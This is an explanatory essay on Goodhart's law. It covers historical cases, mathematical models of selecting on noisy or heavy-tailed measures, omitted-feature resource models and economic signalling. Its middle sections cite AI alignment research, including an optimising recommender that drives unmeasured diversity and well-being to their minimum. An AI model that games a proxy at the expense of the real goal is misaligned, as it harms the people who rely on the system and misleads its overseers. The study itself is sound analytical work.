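# Do Systems Survive When Everyone Games Their Measures?

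## What is gaming, and what would it mean for a system to survive it?

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less reliable once somebody uses it to reward, select or control. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 while discussing monetary policy, and social scientists, biologists and computer scientists have since described much the same pattern in their own fields. For example, a ministry that wants educated children counts exam passes, and a peahen that needs a healthy father for her chicks chooses by the look of his tail. Both rely on a measure that stands in for something harder to observe, and whoever produces the measure can gain by raising it without improving what it stands for. Some such systems fail within months, while others last for decades or, among animals, millions of years despite constant gaming.

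One of the quick failures took place in Hanoi in 1902. Bubonic plague was spreading out of southern China, researchers had recently identified rat fleas as its carriers, and rats had colonised the city's new French sewers. The historian Michael Vann, who found the daily kill records in a colonial archive, told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that some rats climbed the pipes and came out of the toilets in French homes. The administration first sent hired catchers into the sewers. They killed 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June, according to totals Vann read out on the radio programme Freakonomics, but the population did not visibly shrink.

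The city then opened the hunt to the public. Officials had been paying for whole corpses. Nobody wanted thousands of dead rats at city hall, Vann explained in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), so officials asked for the tails instead and paid about a cent for each. Tails arrived by the thousand. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails outside the city. They then found rat farms in the suburban villages and a black market that brought in rats from all over Tonkin, the north of Vietnam.

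The evidence for the rat farms is stronger than the evidence for the story's usual ending, in which the administration cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their worthless rats, and the city had more rats than before. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) tell it this way in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. Vann's own summary for Franceschini doesn't mention a release. In that account, the authorities turned to quarantine, burning the belongings of the sick and seizing corpses, which worked better but angered the population. The older tale of a British bounty on cobras in India also ends with breeders freeing their animals, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, treat that tale as only supposedly historical.

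The affair illustrates most of the terms needed here. The *goal* was fewer rats and, behind that, no plague. The *measure* was the number of tails. The colonial administration was the *evaluator*, which paid by the measure, and the catchers and villagers were the *agents*, whose income depended on it. (John and colleagues write "regulator" for the evaluator and "proxy" for the measure.) Neither evaluators nor agents have to be people. John and colleagues count markets, peahens and the brain's dopamine system as evaluators, and they require little of an agent beyond having more than one way to produce the measure. When the administration paid for corpses, villagers had to hand in dead rats, though they could farm them. The switch to tails gave them a new way to earn, because they could cut the tail off a live rat and leave it to breed.

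*Gaming* is raising the measure in ways that do not serve the goal. When Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, a catcher who killed a sewer rat and handed in its tail raised the count and also did what the city wanted, which is real improvement. A villager who cut off the tail and let the rat go gamed the bounty. If a clerk received fifty tails and entered five hundred, that would be fraud, because the record would be false. Gaming leaves the record accurate, as in Hanoi, where every tail handed in was real.

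In practice the boundaries are unclear. The American psychologist Donald Campbell gives a good example in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a paper on evaluating public programmes (Campbell, 1976; later reprinted in a journal as Campbell, 2011). In Texarkana, contractors taught underachieving children for a fee that depended on each child's gain in test scores. They turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Most observers found this scandalous, but when Campbell wrote, people still disagreed about whether a contractor should be allowed to drill pupils on similar items from other tests.

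A missed goal also doesn't prove that anyone gamed the measure. In 2007 Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia, offered $40 for each wild pig's tail. Freakonomics reports that after a year and a half hunters had claimed more than a thousand bounties, roughly the number of pigs researchers estimated were there at the start, yet the population was growing. Butchers did recall people calling to buy tails. But a drought had also ended, and the base was giving hunters cafeteria waste as bait, which fed the pigs that got away. The bounty might well have failed even if every hunter had been honest.

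### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law comes out of his work as a policy adviser at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, according to his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997). In the early 1970s, central banks began to control inflation by targeting monetary aggregates, which are totals such as cash plus bank deposits. An aggregate looked like a useful intermediate target because a central bank could hope to manage it and because it had moved fairly predictably with national income. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that each country, including the United Kingdom, picked the aggregate with the most stable record. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some loosening was to be expected after the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had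 chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year he proposed a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a humorous throwaway line and says that he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. It later gained some support from a 1985 comparison of developed economies, cited in the Reserve Bank of Australia paper *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*. In each country, the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the untargeted ones. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, since an oil shock hits all the aggregates at once.

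Campbell had presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart spoke. He stated what he called two pessimistic laws about social indicators, "at least for the U.S. scene". The more a society relies on an indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely the indicator is to damage the process it is meant to monitor. His police example shows both effects. Some departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could leave complaints off the books, which made the rate inaccurate. They could also reward a burglar for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This also harmed the work of the courts, because a burglar who confessed to more crimes got a lighter sentence.

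Campbell calls his evidence predominantly anecdotal, and he reports exceptions. He observes that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. His explanation is that jobs, money and power depended on the votes, whereas politicians had until recently hardly used the census. That fits his law, but the cost-of-living index fits it less well, because he lists it among the indicators that already had a regular part in political decisions and also among those that "seem relatively immune to distortion".

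Most people quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the spread of audit through British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997). Her later essay *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) helps to explain the word "good". She writes that audit appears to test how well academics perform, while everyone knows that it tests how amenable they are to audit. Such a number may still be an accurate measure of something, but no longer of what it was meant to measure.

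The three statements make different claims, though people often treat them as one law. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two variables, which tends to collapse when a policymaker tries to use it for control, even if nobody cheats. In Campbell's, corruption increases the more a measure is used. The process being measured also gets worse along with the number, a harm that Goodhart's doesn't include. Strathern's wording allows no degrees or exceptions. Taken literally, a measure is good the day before it becomes a target and bad the day after. This is the strongest of the three claims and the hardest to reconcile with Campbell's cost-of-living index.

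### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal when the measure is optimized. These failures often occur together, and three of them can arise without any agent gaming the measure.

The *regressional* effect is statistical. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest scores also means choosing the largest lucky errors. An employer who hires the best of fifty interviewees will usually get someone good, though less good than the interview suggested. If luck and ability vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a candidate who scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It probably played some part in Goodhart's own case. When a bank picks an aggregate for its unusually stable record, some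 of that stability is likely due to chance, so the aggregate would have become a little less stable even if no one had changed their behaviour.

The *extremal* effect appears when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship does not hold. A wind gauge tracks storm damage well until the wind exceeds what the gauge can handle. Above that speed it reads too low, so the worst storms look milder than they are.

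In the *causal* case, the evaluator breaks the link between the measure and the goal by changing the measure directly. Marks normally reflect learning, but a teacher who raises a class's marks by altering the records doesn't increase what the students have learned.

The *adversarial* effect requires an agent with aims of its own. A job applicant who copies the advertisement's keywords into a CV gets past the filter without becoming more skilled. The Hanoi rat farmers are another example. Most gaming is adversarial, but gaming need not be deliberate. John and colleagues point out that selection on a measure is enough. If only high scorers survive or reproduce, traits that raise the score will spread whether or not they serve the goal.

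### Three things that might survive

Asking whether a system survives gaming raises at least three questions, and much of the disagreement about Goodhart's law comes from confusing them. The first is *survival of the system*, meaning whether the organisation, market or lineage continues to exist and to use a measure, even if it changes measures along the way, as Hanoi did when it went from corpses to tails. The second is *informativeness*, meaning how well the measure still distinguishes better agents from worse ones. The third is *service of the goal*, meaning whether the goal is better achieved with the measure than without it.

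School grades show how these can happen separately. Suppose a school gives three pupils 52, 61 and 70, and ten years later gives pupils with the same attainment 72, 81 and 90. This is *inflation*, a general rise in the measure with no matching rise in the goal. Anyone who compares pupils across the two years will be misled, but a university that chooses among pupils of the same year loses nothing, because the order and the gaps are unchanged. If the school adds another twenty points on a scale that stops at 100, the marks become 92, 100 and 100, and the university can't tell the top two pupils apart. Informativeness has begun to fail because of the ceiling, even though the school is still open and still grading.

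You can't tell from the ranking whether grades serve learning. Pupils may work harder because of grades, or they may neglect whatever the exam leaves out, and the same pupil could come top either way. A measure can also become less informative while still serving its goal. If every learner driver studies the published questions of a theory test, and those questions cover the rules of the road, nearly everyone will pass. You can then tell little from the scores about who is the better driver, but more people know the rules.

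In Hanoi, the bounty ended, the tail count could not distinguish rat catchers from rat breeders, and the city had paid people to breed rats. Because these failures happened together, Hanoi is a poor guide to cases in which only one thing fails. By contrast, monetary targeting outlasted the relationships that justified it, at least for a time. Those relationships had broken down by 1975, but in 1978 the Bank of England's published lecture *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* still discussed which aggregate to choose as the control variable.

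The classic statements give little help with such cases. Goodhart describes the collapse of a statistical relationship, without saying what happens to the institution that relied on it. Campbell gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Strathern says that a measure ceases to be good, which could mean slightly worse than before or worse than useless. John and colleagues more cautiously describe the failure as often only partial, with the measure drifting from the goal where nothing in the system counteracts the pressure. None of them says how far the decline goes, or whether the system must fail along with its measure.

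## Does pushing hard on an imperfect measure always harm the goal?

Researchers have worked out what happens to the goal in simple mathematical models where one optimiser pushes on a measure and nobody tries to game it. In some of these models, pushing harder helps the goal without limit. In others, the benefit levels off or eventually disappears, and in the worst ones the goal ends up lower than if nobody had optimised. The outcome depends mostly on how common very large errors in the measure are and how far the things the measure leaves out can fall.

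### Selecting on a noisy score

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the goal plus a *discrepancy*. For example, a research funder that wants good proposals might rely on reviewers' scores, each of which is the proposal's true quality plus some error. The funder backs every proposal that scores above a threshold, and pushing harder means raising that threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask how raising it affects the average quality of the funded proposals, and whether higher scores among those proposals still go with higher quality.

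Suppose that quality and error follow bell curves centred on zero and are independent, so a proposal's quality doesn't help predict its error. Suppose also that quality has a standard deviation of 2 and error has a standard deviation of 1. Their variances are the squares of these, 4 and 1, so the scores have a variance of 5. Quality accounts for four-fifths of that, so the best guess at a proposal's quality is 0.8 times its score.

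This is the regressional effect again, since a proposal that scores 10 has an expected quality of only 8. But expected quality never stops rising with the score. If the funder backs only proposals that score above 5 (the top 1.3%), their average quality is 4.6. If it backs only those that score above 10 (about four in a million), their average quality is 8.4.

Meanwhile, the score becomes less useful for comparing the winners. Across all proposals, its correlation with quality is 0.89, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The correlation is 0.54 among proposals scoring above 5 and 0.37 among those above 10, and it goes to zero as the threshold rises further. High scores become rare so quickly that nearly every winner is just above the threshold, so the winners' scores are almost the same. Their quality still varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 at any given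 score. Gregory Lewis gives an example from baseball in *Why the tails come apart* (2014). A ball's speed leaving the pitcher's hand closely predicts its speed over the plate, but the fastest balls at one point are not the fastest at the other.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes and call this one *benign*. The measure has lost most of its informativeness among top scorers, but each further point of score still brings 0.8 points of quality.

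| Goodhart effect | What happens as the threshold rises | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The measure stays correlated with the goal among top scorers, and the goal approaches its maximum | A goal with a heavier tail than the discrepancy |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Bell curves for both |
| Weak | The goal stays short of its maximum | A bell-curve goal and an independent, heavy-tailed discrepancy |
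| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | A heavy-tailed discrepancy that is largest where the goal is lowest |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used the words a little differently, with *weak* for a correlation near zero among top scorers and *strong* for a negative one. The later definitions are more useful here because they describe what happens to the goal itself.

### Heavy tails

Now suppose that only the error changes, so that it is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. This is a power law, a standard example of a *heavy tail*, in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The error now averages 1.5, but this raises every proposal's expected score equally and doesn't affect the ranking. The error's variance falls to 0.75, and the overall correlation between score and quality rises slightly to 0.92, so the funder's measure looks better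 by the usual check.

The average quality of the chosen proposals peaks at about 3.7, when the funder takes the best-scoring 2%. It falls to 1.6 for the top one in 700 and to 0.6 for the top one in 7,500. With still stricter selection it falls towards zero, the average of all proposals, and the funder does little better than choosing at random.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain the difference by comparing the most likely ways to reach a very high score. With bell curves, the most likely way is a combination of fairly high quality and a fairly large error, while with a heavy-tailed error it is ordinary quality and one enormous error. In the funder's case, the error alone exceeds 20 in one proposal out of 8,000, whereas quality alone exceeds 20 in fewer than one out of a hundred billion trillion. An error above 40 is only eight times rarer than one above 20.

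*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected value of the goal returns to its average without selection as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's does, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal grows without limit.

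They call the return to the average "catastrophic". A reader of the 2023 post objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and the reply conceded that the goal can't end up lower as long as the error is independent. A better proposal is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one, so the winners can't be worse on average than the whole pool. The funder has wasted the cost of reviewing, which could be considerable, but has not funded worse research, on average, than a lottery would.

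A heavy-tailed error also does little harm when the goal has an even heavier tail. If a few proposals are worth thousands of times as much as a typical one, and the errors are less extreme than that, the highest scores mostly belong to those few. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case where both follow power laws, and find that the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers approaches 1. They also analyse an error with an exponential tail, which is on the border between light and heavy. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the error averages 0.1, the winners' average quality reaches 0.9 once the threshold passes 1, and stays there however high the threshold goes.

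### When bad options have the largest errors

How reassuring these results are depends on whether the error is independent of the goal. One critic, commenting on Thomas and Kwa's post, found independence implausible and gave an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal effect. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more imitation faces than people. Independent noise describes that kind of failure poorly.

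Some kinds of dependence between the goal and the discrepancy change little. If the two follow a joint bell curve and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected goal still rises in proportion to the threshold. The slope is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the discrepancy, and c their covariance, which is negative if the discrepancy tends to be large where the goal is low. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the funder's 0.8. If the discrepancy varies more than the goal, the slope can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the expected goal falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. But such a measure correlates negatively with the goal even in ordinary cases, so an evaluator who tested it on them would probably reject it.

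Other kinds are harder to detect. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that makes bell-curve errors for options within one standard deviation of average quality and is perfectly accurate for all others. Under strong selection, it does worse than a measure that makes the same kind of errors for every option, even though it is more accurate overall. Nearly all its extreme scores belong to middling options with large errors, so the expected quality of the selected options can't rise more than one standard deviation above average. If the errors affected every option, expected quality would rise without limit as selection grew stronger.

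The strong effect occurs only when low quality goes with large errors. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal averages 1 and can't fall below zero, and the discrepancy between measure and goal tends to be larger where the goal is lower. For one choice of tail, doubling a high threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter of its previous value, so strict selection is much worse than choosing at random. Investment funds might behave like this if those with the worst prospects also make the riskiest bets, because they would then fill the top of the one-year rankings.

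El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit as the threshold rises. The discrepancy in their example averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so an evaluator who checked its average and spread separately for good and bad options would find nothing wrong.

### What the measure leaves out

A common reason a measure might rise while the goal suffers is that the optimiser takes resources from something nobody measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this. In the model, the world has several features, all desirable. Increasing any feature uses up a limited resource, and each feature has a minimum value. The optimiser maximises a measure that depends on only some of the features.

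They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature left out of the measure will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted feature a little, use the freed resources to raise a measured one, and get a higher score.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and engagement quality into the measure. As the system optimises, total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls, because the system keeps reducing diversity and well-being for smaller and smaller gains in revenue and engagement quality.

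Driving an omitted feature to its minimum isn't always a mistake, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal". To guarantee harm, they add a condition called *compactness*, which roughly requires that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually run out of resources or fall below whatever level of value you set as acceptable. They prove that, under this condition, maximising the measure pushes true value below any given level, as long as the minimum of some omitted feature is low enough.

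In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm also depends on the proviso about minimums, and in practice those minimums may be too high for any harm to follow. It is too strong because no scale of value with a lowest point can satisfy it, yet measures can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

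Neth illustrates the problem with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, but the measure is x alone. Neither feature can be negative, and resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the one before. True value is highest when the resources are divided equally, so that 2^x = 2^y = 10. Then x and y are each about 3.32, and true value is about 6.64. An optimiser that maximises x will instead set y to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19. Then x and true value are both about 4.25.

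Whether this counts as harm depends on where the optimiser began. Maximising x raises true value by 0.25 from (2, 2), which is worth 4, but lowers it by 1.75 from (3, 3), which is worth 6. Even from (2, 2), the optimiser would have done better to stop at x = 4. It could get that far using spare resources, without reducing y, and true value would be 6. Raising x by the last 0.25 means giving up both units of y.

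Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if no best attainable state has all the omitted features at their minimum. Maximising the measure then can't produce the best attainable outcome.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the measure then ends in a loss compared with doing nothing.

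In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the optimiser starts. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), because the best state with y at zero is worth 4.25. This suggests that a crude measure is more likely to help a system that is doing badly than one already doing fairly well on things nobody measures.

### Floors under unmeasured features

Neth says of the gain from (2, 2) that "the lower bound rescues us". Moving this bound while keeping everything else in the example the same shows how much the gain depends on it.

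| Lowest possible y | Where maximising x ends | True value |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | (4.32, −10) | −5.68 |
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| 3 | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 |
| 4 | (2, 4) | 6 |

Lowering the floor on y from 0 to −10 makes the optimiser give up ten more units of y for a gain of only 0.07 in x. With a floor of 3, it comes within 0.06 of the best attainable value, even though the measure still doesn't count y. A floor of 4 is too high, because it keeps resources in y that would have done more good as x.

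Floors also connect this model with the statistical one. The goal here is x + y and the measure is x, so the discrepancy, the measure minus the goal, is −y. A floor under y therefore caps the discrepancy, which rules out the extreme errors that caused the harm when the funder's scores had a heavy tail.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stricter version of the same idea. If the optimiser keeps every omitted feature at its starting level, and the measure values the remaining features as the evaluator does, then any gain in the measure is an equal gain in true value. They admit that this is hard to arrange when the omitted features are numerous and partly unknown. A floor is less demanding because it only requires noticing when a feature falls below a line, not measuring its exact level, though somebody still has to know that the feature matters.

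A feature left out of the measure can stay above some minimum without anyone enforcing it. Another commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post complained that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their result by assuming that every gain has a cost, which rules out changes that improve several things at once. The complaint is strongest when an omitted feature helps to produce the measured one. A school that cares only about exam results still has a reason to keep its pupils healthy, since sick children do worse in exams. It would stop cutting health spending once further cuts began to lower marks, which would leave spending well above zero, though perhaps well below what the pupils need.

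### Knowing when to stop

The theorems describe what happens as the threshold rises indefinitely or the optimiser runs to completion, so they rarely apply directly to an evaluator who stops earlier. Even with the heavy-tailed errors, the top 5% of proposals had an average quality of about 3.5, so a funder that took them would have done well.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how strictly to select in heavy-tailed cases, based on the overall correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, they advise against selecting much more strictly than the top half. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are better read as a warning than as an estimate. Under the same rule, the funder would have stopped at the top 43%, although average quality kept improving until about the top 2%. In one of El-Mhamdi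 and Hoang's own examples, where both goal and discrepancy follow power laws, the rule gives a limit of the top one in 256, but the correlation turns negative only around the top one in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case where a good overall correlation is badly misleading. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, while the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal. They don't treat this toy example as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that a correlation across all options can be a poor guide to how well the top-scoring option serves the goal.

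To predict the turning point, an evaluator would need to know the tail of the discrepancy, but extreme cases are scarce in any sample. The evaluator would also need to observe the goal to calculate any discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list estimating such tails as an open problem. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that the strong effect is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. The first conclusion seems right for most practical purposes, but the second needs more support. An evaluator who doesn't know the tail can't rule out the strong effect, but this doesn't show that the worst options have the largest errors. Competition for limited resources is a better reason to expect something like the strong effect, though in that case the damage stops at the floor.

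Neth points out that the resource model also leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour, and that without further assumptions it doesn't show how soon the harm arrives. The statistical models leave out strategic behaviour too. In them, the reviewers' errors stay the same when the funder raises the threshold, whereas real applicants would find out what reviewers like and write their proposals to suit.

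## How much can a measure tell when everyone is gaming it?

Applicants who learn what reviewers like will score higher, but the scores don't necessarily become less informative. If every applicant gains five points this way, the reviewers can subtract five points. Gaming makes scores less informative when some agents are better at it than others for reasons unrelated to what the evaluator wants to know. Even then, some information normally remains. In a standard model where agents vary as much in gaming ability as in quality, a measure that everyone games can still remove about 70% of the evaluator's error.

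### When good agents can raise the measure more cheaply

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes a market where workers acquire education only to impress employers, yet employers still learn how productive each worker is. Employers can't observe how productive applicants will be, but they can see how much education each one has. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of output each and the other produces 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, so acquiring it counts as gaming, though nobody lies. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, including time and tedium as well as fees.

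Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.2 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement would cost a less productive worker 1.2 and leave 0.8, so that worker does better by skipping education and taking the wage of 1. The same education costs a more productive worker 0.6 and leaves 1.4, so it is worth getting. Only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer's expectations are right and education predicts productivity perfectly.

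Any requirement between 1 and 2 would work equally well, so it can inflate within that range without becoming less informative. If it rose gradually from 1.2 to 1.9, each productive worker would spend 0.95 on education instead of 0.6, and employers would know only what they knew before.

Signalling wastes effort. If the groups are equally large and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average product, 1.5. With a requirement of 1.2, the less productive workers end up with 1 and the more productive with 1.4, so everyone is worse off, yet no worker can gain by opting out alone. If only one worker in ten is highly productive, the average product is 1.1 and the productive workers gain by signalling, though the workers as a whole still lose what they spend on education. In this example the employer's knowledge doesn't increase output, because each worker produces the same amount with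 or without it. An employer who used that knowledge to put people in suitable jobs would get some benefit from the wasted effort.

The employer can tell the two groups apart only if education costs them different amounts. If it cost both the same, they would face the same choice. Economists call the necessary condition *single crossing*, which means that each further increase in the measure costs better agents less. Biologists have used similar reasoning to explain why some animals have ornaments that burden them.

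### Exaggeration that readers can undo

In Spence's example, only the better workers raise the measure. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) analyses situations where everyone inflates it, as when academic advisers write overly positive letters of recommendation.

Suppose an adviser gains one unit of satisfaction for each point by which a recommendation letter raises the reader's opinion of a student. Exaggerating by e points loses the adviser e²/10 units, since bigger lies are riskier or more embarrassing. The adviser then does best by exaggerating by five points. A student who deserves 70 gets a letter worth 75, and a student who deserves 80 gets 85. A reader who understands this subtracts five from every letter and learns what each student deserves.

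Single crossing holds here too. The adviser's penalty for writing a letter worth 85 is only 2.5 if the student deserves 80, but 22.5 if the student deserves 70. The advisers gain nothing by exaggerating, but an adviser who stopped alone would harm their own students, because readers would still subtract five from every letter.

Readers who take the letters literally will overrate every student. Kartik and colleagues find that such credulous readers can keep messages informative for everyone else, even if lying carries no penalty. Suppose half of all investors believe a financial analyst's forecasts and half correct for exaggeration, and the analyst wants investors to overvalue a stock by 1 on average. The analyst then exaggerates by 2. The credulous half overvalue the stock by 2, the others value it correctly, and exaggerating more would raise the average above what the analyst wants. Kartik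 and colleagues see this as a possible reason to make banks separate research from investment banking, because the separation would protect credulous investors without affecting those who already correct for exaggeration.

These results require a scale with no upper limit. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* finds that when the scale has a top, some agents of different quality always send the same highest messages, however strong the deterrent to lying. Subtraction can't separate these agents, just as it couldn't separate the school marks that reached 100.

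### When some agents are better at gaming than others

Even on an unlimited scale, subtracting the average inflation fails if agents inflate their scores by different amounts. Suppose two college applicants both score 70. One would have scored 70 without any preparation, while the other would have scored 55 but gained 15 points from expensive tutoring. If the college subtracts the average gain of 7.5, it credits both with 62.5, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. The college can't work out both an applicant's untutored score and their gain from tutoring when all it has is their final score and the average gain.

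*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents a general model of this problem. Agents differ in their *natural action*, the level of the measure they would choose if nobody were judging them, and in their *gaming ability*, how easily they can raise that level. As the stakes rise, the measure reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural action. Showing the measure to more observers can also make it less informative for those who already use it. If landlords and employers began checking credit scores, for example, borrowers would have more reason to try to raise them, and lenders might learn less from them.

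A later paper by the same economists, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021), examines how an evaluator should use such a measure. An agent's natural action is η (eta) and its gaming ability is γ (gamma). The evaluator wants to know η. For a search engine, η might be how relevant a website really is to a query, and γ how skilled its owner is at search engine optimisation. The evaluator sees only the measure x and assigns a reward, such as a search ranking, by the rule

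y = βx + β₀.

The number β is the weight on the measure, and β₀ is a constant. Agents know the rule and respond by choosing

x = η + mβγ,

where m describes how easily anyone can manipulate the measure. One way to derive this response is to suppose that adding g points to the measure costs an agent g²/(2mγ). Each point brings a reward of β. The cost of another point, g/(mγ), reaches that level when g = mβγ, so the agent stops there. Agents therefore game more when the measure carries more weight, and skilled gamers respond the most.

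The evaluator's loss is the average squared difference between the reward y and the true value η. If gaming ability didn't vary, the evaluator could subtract the same mβγ from every score and recover η exactly. Frankel and Kartik stress that the loss in their model arises because some website owners do more search engine optimisation than others and some students have better access to test preparation, not merely because optimisation and preparation exist.

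### Choosing the weight

Frankel and Kartik work through a case where m is 1, η and γ both have a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The evaluator sets β₀ to correct for the average amount of gaming, so only differences between agents matter. An agent whose natural action is one unit above average then gets a reward that is 1 − β too low, while one whose gaming ability is one unit above average gets a reward that is β² too high. The expected loss is

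(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The second term grows quickly because the weight β enters it twice. A larger β makes agents game more and makes the evaluator respond more strongly to the gamed scores.

The loss arises because gaming makes the measure less informative and because the evaluator may not make the best use of the information that remains.

| Weight β | How an evaluator might arrive at it | Loss from missing information | Loss from poor use of the rest | Total loss |
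|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignoring the measure | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | Choosing the best rule and keeping to it | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | Using the rule that best fits the data it produces | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | Trusting the measure as if nobody gamed it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At a weight of 0, nobody games the measure and it reveals η perfectly, but the evaluator doesn't use it. At a weight of 1, the evaluator does no better than by ignoring the measure, even though it still contains half its original information. Without a correction for average gaming, a weight of 1 could be even worse. The best rule lies between these extremes and removes 71% of the loss.

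An evaluator could easily come to trust the measure fully by studying data from before it carried any reward, when x equalled η. After agents responded, a new analysis would give a weight of 0.5. Agents would then game less, so the next analysis would give 0.8, and later ones 0.61, 0.73, and so on towards 0.68. At 0.68, the evaluator's rule fits the data that agents produce in response to it, so the evaluator has no reason to revise it. Frankel and Kartik call this a *fixed point*.

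They prove that the evaluator can do better by giving the measure less weight than at the fixed point. A weight slightly below 0.68 is still close to the best use of the data, so the reduction does almost no direct harm. It also weakens the incentive to game, and the resulting gain in information is much larger than the harm. Further reductions help until the weight reaches 0.59.

Under the best rule, the evaluator therefore deliberately underuses the data. When the weight is 0.59, the data would justify 0.74, and an evaluator who switched before agents noticed would reduce the loss from 0.289 to 0.258. Once agents adjusted to the new weight, however, the loss would rise to 0.370. To keep the loss at 0.289, the evaluator has to forgo the temporary improvement.

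The same conflict can occur on a scale with a ceiling, even if everyone is equally good at gaming. Frankel and Kartik give a pass-or-fail example, which might describe a safety certificate. Suppose half of all firms are safe and have the certificate automatically, while an unsafe firm can fake one at a cost of 0.3. The evaluator would like to rate safe firms 1 and unsafe firms 0. If the evaluator rates every certified firm 1, every unsafe firm fakes a certificate. An evaluator who realises this rates certified firms 0.5 and uncertified firms 0, but an unsafe firm still gains more by faking than the 0.3 it costs. Every firm is then certified, so the evaluator can't tell which are safe, and the average squared error is 0.25.

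Suppose instead that the evaluator commits to rating certified firms 0.65 and uncertified firms 0.35. Faking a certificate then gains a firm no more than it costs, so unsafe firms have no reason to do it, and the certificate identifies every safe firm. The average squared error falls to about 0.12. But the evaluator has to keep giving 0.35 to firms it knows are unsafe, because lowering their rating would make faking worthwhile again.

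### Why competing evaluators rely on the measure too much

A dominant search engine might be able to keep to a rule like this, since website owners respond mainly to its policy. A single bank in a competitive market has little effect on how much borrowers game their credit scores. If all the banks gave the scores a weight of 0.59, the most accurate weight would be 0.74, so a bank that switched to 0.74 would judge borrowers more accurately than its rivals. The other banks would have the same reason to switch, and gaming would increase as they did.

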